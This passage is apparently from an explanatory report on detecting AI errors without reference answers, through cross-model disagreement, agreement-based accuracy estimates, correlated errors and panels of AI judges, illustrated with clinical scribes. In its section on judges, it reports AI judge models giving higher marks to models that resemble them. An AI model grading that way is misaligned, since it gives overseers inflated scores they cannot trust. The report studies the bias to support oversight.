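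A difference between two compilers was only a candidate error, because the C programming language leaves some choices to the compiler and both results can be correct. McKeeman's software discarded such cases and then automatically shortened the rest, cutting programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines that showed the same problem. This could take more than 10,000 compilations, but it saved developers from untangling a huge, meaningless program. An inspector of AI scribes could similarly cut a 20-minute recording down to the one sentence that still makes the scribe write the wrong drug.

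McKeeman's tests found new bugs every day, most of them in the other compilers he used for comparison. Developers sometimes objected that "Nobody would do that" in real code, and teams with long backlogs had little use for more bug reports. McKeeman concluded that the method works best on software that is already fairly good, because discrepancies are then rare enough to deserve attention.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing with a later tool, Csmith. The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. By November 2013 the count had reached 481, including about 120 mistranslations, according to *A Systematic Impact Study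 for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019).

Voting worked well for compilers. Yang and colleagues never saw a majority of compilers produce the same wrong output, or even two unrelated compilers do so. They suspected that most bugs arise in a stage of translation that each compiler handles in its own way. They also designed their program generator, Csmith, to write only programs with a single correct meaning. An inspector of AI scribes cannot count on either advantage, because two good clinical notes can differ in hundreds of words and two products may run on the same language model.

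The two systems can also be an old and a new version of one product. In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe engineers at Google running two versions of a program on the same input. An outside inspector could replay a fixed set of consultations after each update to a scribe and compare the new notes with the old ones, if someone had saved them. The inspector should first run the old version several times on the same consultations to see how much its notes vary without an update.

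### Looking for contradictions in one system

An inspector with only one system to examine can still check whether the system's answers to logically linked questions contradict each other. Ammann and Knight (1986), in *Data Diversity*, proposed running the same program on several logically equivalent versions of an input and comparing the results. For example, an inspector could flip a head scan left to right and run both versions through a tool that detects bleeding. If the tool finds a bleed in the original, it should find the same bleed on the other side of the flipped scan. If it finds none there, one of the two readings is wrong.

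Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. A model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is wrong about both, but the check misses the error because the answers are consistent.

The same check can prove that two models share an error, which comparing their answers to a single question cannot do. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false statement in 10. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement, so the inspector can be certain of 6 shared errors without knowing any arithmetic. The other 4 look exactly like correct agreement. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers,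 after correcting for a tendency to say yes. The check is weakest on models that have learned to be consistent, because their remaining errors rarely produce contradictions.

Asking the same question in different words has a similar weakness. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, varied financial questions in ten ways and found that models sometimes gave the same wrong answer to every version. A scribe that has learned the wrong spelling of a drug could likewise repeat it every time, and the check would miss the error.

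Different questions can also be logically linked. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used mutually exclusive categories, so if a set of classifiers put one item in two of them, at least one classifier had to be wrong. They combined these violations with patterns of agreement to estimate the classifiers' accuracy to within a few percentage points without reference answers. Clinical notes contain many similar links. A note that records that the patient takes no regular medicines, but also records the renewal of a repeat prescription, needs checking regardless of what any other scribe wrote.

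### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

With three systems, an inspector can sometimes work out how often each is wrong without finding a single error. An earlier paper of the same title, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell's *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, starts from an equation for yes-or-no questions. If *a* and *b* are the error rates of two systems and *s* is the share of cases on which both are wrong, then:

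agreement = 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*s*

For A and B this gives 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 + 0.01, or 86%, as in the table. An inspector knows the 86% but not the three quantities on the other side. If errors are independent, *s* equals *a* × *b*, and the equation becomes:

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2*a*)(1 − 2*b*)

That still leaves two unknowns. Adding C, with error rate *c*, gives three equations for three unknowns. A and B agree on 86% of cases, B and C on 86%, and A and C on 82%, so:

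- (1 − 2*a*)(1 − 2*b*) = 0.72
- (1 − 2*b*)(1 − 2*c*) = 0.72
- (1 − 2*a*)(1 − 2*c*) = 0.64

Multiplying the two equations that contain *a* and dividing by the one that doesn't gives (1 − 2*a*)² = 0.64, so *a* is 10%. The same steps give 5% for B and 10% for C. All three figures match the true error rates. The inspector also has to assume that each system does better than chance, because three systems that were wrong 90%, 95% and 90% of the time would agree just as often.

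The result depends heavily on the systems' errors being independent. Suppose A and C share 50 of their 100 errors, while B's errors remain independent of both A's and C's. A and C now agree on 90% of cases, and the same calculation puts A's error rate at about 5% and B's at about 10%. The inspector would wrongly conclude that A was more accurate than B, and could not detect the mistake from the three agreement rates alone.

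Platanios, Blum and Mitchell also tried to estimate error rates without assuming that systems err independently. Three systems have seven unknown error rates, one for each system and one for each combination of systems erring together, but only four agreement equations, so infinitely many solutions fit. The researchers chose the solution with the least dependence between errors, and their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true rates on two real datasets. This works when dependence is fairly weak, but agreement rates alone can't show that it is. In Koomullil's sample, all three language models differed from the human answer on 3.8% of descriptions, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors had been independent.

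Decades earlier, Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for estimating how often different observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, perhaps from a majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate each observer's error rates, then improves the guess by giving more weight to the observers who seem reliable. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. The method assumes that, for a given true answer, one observer's mistake makes another's no more likely.

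In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) needed only two tests, but used them in two populations with different rates of disease. They wanted to avoid treating an established test as perfect, because that makes a new one look worse than it is. They noted that this had already happened to computer diagnosis when researchers took the physician's diagnosis as correct.

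Hui and Walter's example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. The six unknowns were how often each test missed the disease, how often each raised a false alarm, and how common the disease was in each group. The results supplied six independent figures, just enough to solve for the unknowns. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux had missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%.

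That is close agreement, but the model assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups and that the two tests err independently. Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two skin tests are less clearly independent, since a patient whose skin reacts weakly might test negative on both. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies their approach to machine-learning classifiers. An inspector could use it to compare two scan readers on patients from a screening clinic and an emergency department, but a reader that makes more errors on blurred emergency scans would violate the assumption of equal error rates.

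Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, relax the independence assumption for AI systems. Their method uses answers from three or more systems, which can all do worse on, say, long or badly written texts, as long as the statistician can measure those features and adjust for them. Among texts with the same true answer and the same measured features, the systems' errors must still be independent. To make this more plausible, they suggest using models from different families and varying the prompts at random. The method is for research that uses AI-labelled data, such as a study of whether censors remove posts about corruption, and doesn't identify which individual labels are wrong.

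With more than three systems, the inspector can partly test the assumption that their errors are independent. A, B and C give one estimate of A's error rate, and A, B and D give another. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, some of the errors are not independent. Matching estimates do not rule out shared mistakes. If all four systems make the same mistakes to the same degree, every group of three gives the same estimate, and every estimate is too low.

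## How well does disagreement between language models flag wrong answers?

A second language model can flag some wrong answers that the first would repeat every time, but it misses many others. In published tests, disagreement between the models usually separates wrong answers from right ones better than the first model's own uncertainty does. Even so, an inspector can't trust every answer on which the models agree.

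### Errors that a model repeats

Asking a model the same question several times can expose invented answers, which often change between attempts, but it misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They collected one answer from a model with randomness switched off, then 15 more with some randomness. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they counted the error as self-consistent.

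They did this for nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeating the question therefore reveals a smaller share of larger models' errors. These models date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's best, so the trend may not have continued.

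Studies of error detection usually report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, reached an AUROC of 0.88 on Llama-3.1-8B's errors in science questions when those errors varied between attempts. On the model's self-consistent errors it scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, because these errors by definition never vary, while some right answers do.

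Another model often avoids the same mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore passed a model's answers through a second model and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activity. In detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a classifier trained on Qwen's own internal activity scored 0.83, and one trained on Llama-3.1-70B's scored 0.87. An inspector could run Llama without access to the deployed model's weights, but would still need answers already marked right or wrong to train the classifier, whereas the next three methods need no marked answers.

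### Scoring an answer with a second model

Language models produce text in short pieces called tokens and assign a probability to every possible next token. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run the question and the first model's answer through a second model, the verifier. They record the probability *p* that the verifier assigns to each of the answer's *T* tokens, given the question and the tokens before it. They then calculate:

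cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) × sum of log *p* over the answer's tokens)

Suppose a drug's name has two tokens. If the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the perplexity is about 1.2. If it gives them 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, and the answer is worth checking. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns that year a low probability.

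A second score measures how evenly the verifier spreads its probabilities at each position, whatever token the first model chose:

cross-model entropy = −(1/*T*) × sum over positions of (sum over all possible tokens of *p* log *p*)

One of the two scores is high when the verifier gives no next token a much higher probability than the others. Both scores come from a single pass over existing text. The inspector needs only the question and the deployed system's answer, and can use any open model as the verifier.

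Gorbett and Jana tested seven open models, with 270 million to 8 billion weights, on up to 2,000 questions per benchmark. The table gives the average AUROC for pairs in which the verifier was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the model it checked.

| Benchmark | First model's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy | Second model answers too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
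| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA, with a text to consult | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

In the last column, the verifier answers the question itself and a program checks whether the two answers match. This comparison did best on every benchmark, by a wide margin in arithmetic. It takes more compute because the verifier has to generate its answer token by token. Gorbett and Jana put the compute at between 1 and *T* times that of a single pass. For a one-word answer, a single pass saves negligible compute, so an inspector may as well ask the second model the question. Exact matching is useless for a 300-word clinical note, so the single pass is more attractive there, although perplexity can also penalise a correct answer for unexpected wording.

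The scores are poor when the verifier has the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it checks. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA with a text to consult, the two models were almost equally accurate, and perplexity reached only 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. But on multiple-choice questions, a verifier of similar size from another family worked about as well as a much stronger one. Every verifier in the experiment was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so the results don't establish whether a less accurate model can check a more accurate one.

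### Differences in meaning across a group

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare whole answers by meaning. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates a similarity between each pair of answers, with 1 for identical meaning. The method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, uses three quantities:

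- self-inconsistency = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and the group's answers
- cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − self-inconsistency

If a model always gives the same answer, its self-inconsistency is 0. If that answer has an average similarity of 0.6 to the group's answers, cross-model disagreement and total uncertainty are both 0.4. An error that a model repeats every time can therefore still get a high uncertainty score.

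The group consisted of five open models from different developers, including the model under test. Each had 7 to 9 billion weights and gave two answers per question. The baseline used ten answers from the model under test alone, so both methods generated the same number of answers. Across ten benchmarks, the combined AUROC rose from 0.71 for self-inconsistency to 0.75 for total uncertainty. The largest average gain, from 0.58 to 0.73, was on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. On short factual questions, the method raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

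Drawing more answers from one model did not match the results of using all five. On TriviaQA, 20 answers from Mistral-7B gave 0.76, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.87. On a single graphics processor, a TriviaQA run took 392 seconds with the group and 244 seconds with one model. Most of the extra time was spent loading the models. With five processors in parallel, the group took about 78 seconds.

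Hamidieh and colleagues found the method weakest where a question has many good answers, as in summarising, because correct answers then differ too. Adding answers from less accurate models can help or hurt, depending on the task. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models at arithmetic problems, and adding the others' answers reduced its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. But on TriviaQA, small models helped to check the much stronger Qwen2.5-32B.

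### Checking an answer sentence by sentence

A pharmacist who receives only a high score for a long note still has to find the mistake. Finch-Zk, which Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, developed at Amazon Web Services, narrows the search to particular sentences:

1. It puts the question in seven versions and collects ten answers from four models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.
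2. It splits the answer under test into sentences.
3. An AI judge, Claude 3 Haiku, compares each sentence with each of the ten answers. It gives 0 if the answer supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it doesn't settle the matter.
4. The sentence's score is the weighted average of these ten marks. A contradiction has a weight of 4, support 2 and an undecided mark 1.

A score of 0.67 or more marks the sentence as contradicted, and one such sentence marks the whole answer as wrong. If six answers contradict a sentence and four support it, the score is 24 ÷ 32, or 0.75. If three contradict it and seven support it, the score is 12 ÷ 26, or 0.46, so the sentence stays undecided even if those three are right.

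The main test used FELM, a set of 847 ChatGPT answers in which people had marked the errors. When Finch-Zk marked a whole answer as wrong, it was correct 84% of the time, but it caught only 53% of the wrong answers. The harmonic mean of these two figures, called F1, was 65, compared with 62 for SelfCheckGPT, an older consistency method. When Finch-Zk marked an individual sentence as wrong, it was correct 46% of the time, and it caught 53% of the wrong sentences.

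Using four models instead of one raised F1 by about 3 points for whole answers and by less than 1 point for sentences. This understates the value of a second model, because ChatGPT wrote the answers and the single model was Claude 4 Sonnet, so the comparison already included a second model in both cases. Replacing the judge with Llama 4 Scout raised F1 for whole answers by more, to 76.

Finch-Zk can also rewrite the sentences it flags. On 198 graduate-level science questions, this raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8%. Accuracy did not rise when all the comparison answers came from Claude 4 Sonnet itself. Comparing these two results is a fairer test of whether using another model helps, but the gain was only eight questions.

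On the same questions, writing an answer cost about 1 cent, and checking it cost 35 cents and took 19 seconds. Using three comparison answers and a judge that read all the sentences at once reduced the cost of checking to 8 cents. Checking 100,000 clinical notes a day at 35 cents each would cost $35,000 daily.

Goel and colleagues describe Finch-Zk as ready for deployment, but they tested it on benchmarks. Gorbett and Jana, and Hamidieh and colleagues, also tested their methods on benchmarks, and none of the three papers reports a trial on live traffic. Benchmark questions usually contain everything a second model needs to answer them. To check an AI scribe's note, the second model would also need the recording or a reliable transcript of the consultation.

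### When models review medical advice

The best clinical evidence concerns models that revise one another's advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists. It has 100 basic cases and 1,000 variants, and 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. For the 2026 revision, the researchers tested 20 language models and four AI tools that consult medical sources. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

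The researchers then had models review their own advice, review another model's advice, or combine several independent answers. With team size and final reviewer held constant, teams that included a different model scored 2.6 percentage points higher than self-review, on a scale that gives more weight to more harmful errors. The choice of final reviewer mattered more, and some teams did no better than the best single model. Wu and colleagues think that models from different developers make partly different errors, which a review can catch. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), which tested councils of four models on 100 written eye cases, also suggests that structured disagreement may explain such benefits. But improvement after review doesn't show how often disagreement alone would have identified the dangerous advice.

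More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Cross-model perplexity scores the tokens in an answer, and Finch-Zk scores its sentences, so neither gives a score to a test that the answer never mentions. To catch omissions, an inspector could also check whether each recommendation from the second model appears in the first model's answer.

### Sending cases to human review

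A clinic can use a disagreement score by setting a threshold and sending every note that scores above it to a pharmacist. Hamidieh and colleagues tested a similar use by discarding the most doubtful answers. On HotpotQA, the five models were right about 63% of the time on average. Discarding the 20% of answers with the highest total uncertainty raised accuracy on the rest to 69%, while discarding by self-inconsistency raised it to 66%.

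Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, 50 of them wrong, and a score with an AUROC of 0.75. The table assumes that the scores of right and wrong notes follow bell curves of equal width.

| Share of correct notes flagged | Notes to review | Errors found | Errors in a random sample of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 12 | 3 |
| 10% | 114 | 19 | 6 |
| 20% | 217 | 27 | 11 |
| 50% | 516 | 41 | 26 |

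At the stricter thresholds, the score helps the pharmacist find two to four times as many errors in the same reviewing time. Even if the pharmacist reads half the notes, 9 errors remain in the other half.

The simplest way to choose a threshold is by capacity. If the pharmacist can read 60 notes in every 1,000, the clinic sends the 60 with the highest scores. This needs no reference answers, but the number of errors that reach patients then depends on staffing.

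A better rule compares the cost of a review with the harm it could prevent:

review the note if its chance of being wrong > cost of a review ÷ cost of a missed error

If a review costs $5 and a missed error costs $50 on average, the clinic should review every note with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. In the example, that is about 118 notes. If a missed error costs $500, the cut-off falls to 1%, and the clinic could skip only about 100 of the 1,000 notes. For errors that serious, a score of this quality does little to help the clinic decide which notes to skip. The rule assumes that the reviewer will recognise the error.

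The clinic must first find out how its scores relate to error rates, because a perplexity of 10 does not mean a 10% chance of error. Experts can review a random sample of notes from each range of scores and calculate the share that are wrong. The clinic should choose the threshold on one set of notes and measure the threshold's performance on another. Goel and colleagues chose Finch-Zk's thresholds using FELM and the science questions and reported its results on the same benchmarks, so those results may look somewhat better than they would on new material.

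The clinic should repeat the sampling after each update to the scribe or the verifier, because the same score may then correspond to a different error rate. It also needs to keep sampling notes that score below the threshold, because any errors that both models share will be in those notes.

Reviewers must also act on what they see. In a randomised trial within NOHARM, 101 doctors wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Access to AI improved their plans, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the AI had given them. A clinic should therefore record what the pharmacist did with each flag and have someone else check a sample of the dismissed flags.

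## What if the compared systems make the same mistakes?

Programmers who work alone can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities work alone from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million simulated inputs.

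Six of the versions never failed, and the average version failed on only 700 inputs in a million. *N*-version programming relies on a vote, which can go wrong when at least two versions out of three fail together. On average this happened on 40 inputs in a million, according to Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. If the versions had failed independently, it would have happened on only one or two, and voting would have made failures more than 400 times rarer instead of about 17 times.

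Avižienis, who had proposed *N*-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They blamed a "casual programming process", classroom programmers and a task too small to allow much variety. Their own later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, produced six versions in six languages. Among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, they found only one identical pair.

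Knight and Leveson replied that a vote compares outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the underlying faults are identical. In their programs, unrelated faults in different parts of the code had caused failures on the same inputs. All the correlated failures involved versions from both universities, so copying is an unlikely explanation. One programmer with more than ten years' professional experience wrote a version whose faults coincided with those in the version by a student with none. A separate NASA experiment with 20 versions from four universities also found that failures were not independent.

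Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, accepted that nobody could assume that versions fail independently, but was more optimistic about voting. In a later experiment, 11 of 12 thoroughly tested versions were free of known faults, so in any group of three, the others could outvote the faulty one. Voting therefore deserves the most confidence when the individual programs are already reliable, which is also when it is least needed.

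### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how isolated programmers could produce failures that coincide. They gave each input a difficulty, which is the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. For two programs chosen at random:

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

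The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so this is the only situation in which the failures are independent.

Suppose AI tools misread 10% of 1,000 scans on average. If every scan were equally hard, two tools would misread about 10 of the same scans. Now suppose that 800 scans are clear and 200 are blurred, and that 2.5% of tools misread each clear scan while 40% misread each blurred one. The average is still 10%, but two tools would misread about 33 of the same scans, even if their developers had never shared any data or code.

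Bishop describes a more optimistic refinement by Littlewood and Miller. If two teams use different development methods, they may find different inputs hard. In principle, their programs could then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Failures can also coincide because of the rules that turn a program's intermediate results into an output. Suppose two programs mark a patient as urgent if they detect any of ten warning signs, and each independently detects a sign that isn't there in a random 10% of patients. This causes an error only among the 20% of patients who have no real sign, because the others are urgent anyway. Each program is wrong on 2% of all patients, and both are wrong on 0.2%, which is five times the 0.04% that independent failures would give. The missile program contained many rules of this kind, so Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst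 case.

Language models have made it cheap to write extra versions of a program, and people are experimenting with this again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). If the same model writes every version, the versions may well make mistakes on the same inputs.

### How correlation hides errors

Gorbett and colleagues give an exact formula for false agreement, the event that two systems both accept the same false claim:

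false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two systems' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is zero when the errors are independent and rises as the systems fail on the same cases more often. Each square root is the standard deviation of one system's errors, counting an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The paper applies the formula to false claims only, but the same algebra holds for all errors on yes-or-no cases.

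In the earlier example, system A was wrong on 10% of 1,000 cases and system B on 5%, so both would be wrong on 5 cases if their errors were independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218 ≈ 0.025, so both would be wrong on about 25 cases.

| Error correlation | Cases both get wrong | Disagreements to review | Share of B's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
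| 0 | 5 | 140 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 127 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 101 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 75 | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 | 50 | 0% |

The correlation can't exceed 0.69 here because A makes more errors than B. At 0.69, A makes every mistake B makes, so reviewing the disagreements finds only A's other errors.

As the correlation rises, the two systems agree more often, although each system's accuracy stays the same. If disagreements fall from 140 to 101 after a software update, the systems may only have become more alike, for example because both vendors have switched to the same language model. An inspector might easily mistake this for an improvement in the systems.

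### Shared errors in language models

Correlations around 0.3 are realistic for language models. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. Pairs of models judged the same claims from five datasets covering subjects such as simple facts, common misconceptions and film reviews. The researchers took each model's verdict both from its text output and from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

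On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims when judged by their text outputs and 9.1% when judged by one type of white-box probe. (The researchers had adjusted the text verdicts so that the models said yes equally often under both methods.) The improvement came almost entirely from each check becoming more accurate. The two checks did not become more independent, since the error correlation was 0.25 for text and 0.28 for the probes. Even with probes, disagreement between the models exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate model's errors.

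Choosing models from different families helped very little. With one type of probe, it reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the rest comes from the models' individual error rates. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, so a model's family is a poor guide to whether it will be a useful check.

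An inspector can prove that some shared errors exist without any reference answers. If two models both accept a statement and its opposite, they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues call the rate of such cases the consistency floor, because the true rate of false agreement can't be lower. They also prove that the models' answers alone can't justify a higher floor. When both models accept one statement and reject its opposite, the inspector sees the same answers whichever statement is true.

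On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text outputs were false, and the guaranteed minimum was 2% to 11%. The guarantee holds only if exactly one statement in each pair is true. "The patient takes aspirin" and "the patient takes warfarin" is not a valid pair, because a patient may take both or neither.

The experiment used short verdicts without written reasoning, so it may not predict how models behave when they reason at length. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a much larger set of models. It covers two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options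 at random. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

More accurate models chose the same wrong answers more often. On the smaller leaderboard, the researchers' statistical model estimates this rate at about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company or an architecture mattered more than accuracy.

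Mistakes in the benchmarks could partly explain why more accurate models share more errors. If a reference answer is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong. But some similarities are hard to dismiss. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An inspector who paired them because they came from different companies would have had almost no independent check.

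Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure removes this effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

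The similarity measure uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the possible answers. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with capability. Harder questions explained little of the increase.

The same researchers found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, so the problem of self-preference extends to models built by other developers. The effect remained after they controlled for accuracy. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B correct on 67%. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

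A judge model that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer correct whichever model gives it, even if the judge doesn't favor its own brand. Kim and colleagues found that judges consequently overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. A hospital that used an older model to grade a newer scribe could get a score that was too low, and the hospital would have to check some of the judge's verdicts to find out.

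### Panels of AI judges

Adding more judges gives much less extra information than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

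effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's method for weighting unreliable observers did slightly worse than a simple majority vote. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of independent votes to 1.9, and the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different families.

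Many of the items were ambiguous, so a judge could be marked wrong for taking a reasonable minority view. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still provided only about 2.7 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation.

Panels can still be useful, because an inspector may not know which judge is best and a panel can do better than its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to validate data for online shopping, estimated that its 21 judge configurations provided only 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every one of them. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family was more useful than giving an existing model a new prompt.

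AI judges with very different designs may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two "decision models", which return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The language models gave the same answer as one of these decision models, Jev, in 96.0% of their verdicts on Jev's most confident errors, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

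In that experiment, some of the apparent errors may reflect human raters' unwritten habits, such as giving generous marks. The researchers also simulated a system that sent a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model. Even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight to give the best result, the system was at most only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. It did save money, because the decision models were much cheaper.

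### People whom every system fails

When one company's system makes a mistake about someone, that person may be able to go to another company, but this doesn't help if every available system makes the same mistake. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems for text, images and speech across 11 datasets and found people whom every system had misclassified. When individual systems improved over time, the improvements rarely helped these people and mostly helped those whom at least one competitor already classified correctly.

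Kim and colleagues simulated how shared judgements could affect job applicants. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs against the same job description, and each interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of the difference is legitimate, because an applicant without the necessary skills should rank low everywhere. But if every model misinterprets the same foreign qualification, comparing the firms' rankings won't reveal the mistake, because they will all reflect it.

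### Choosing a more independent check

Buying the second system from a different company is the easiest remedy, but on this evidence it is a weak one. None of these experiments isolates the effect of different training data. Goel and colleagues, who studied similarity between models, also found preliminary signs that a different architecture might not be enough. An inspector would do better to measure how often a particular pair of systems both fail on the same case, using a sample of cases with reference answers.

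A more accurate checker can help more. In the 1,000-case example, halving A's error rate to 5% would reduce the shared errors from 25 to 17 if the correlation stayed at 0.3. Gorbett and colleagues also found that the most accurate probes were the best way to identify false claims that weaker probes had jointly accepted. But more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so the correlation might rise. If it rose to 0.47, there would be 25 shared errors again, and the only benefit would be that the expert had about half as many disagreements to review.

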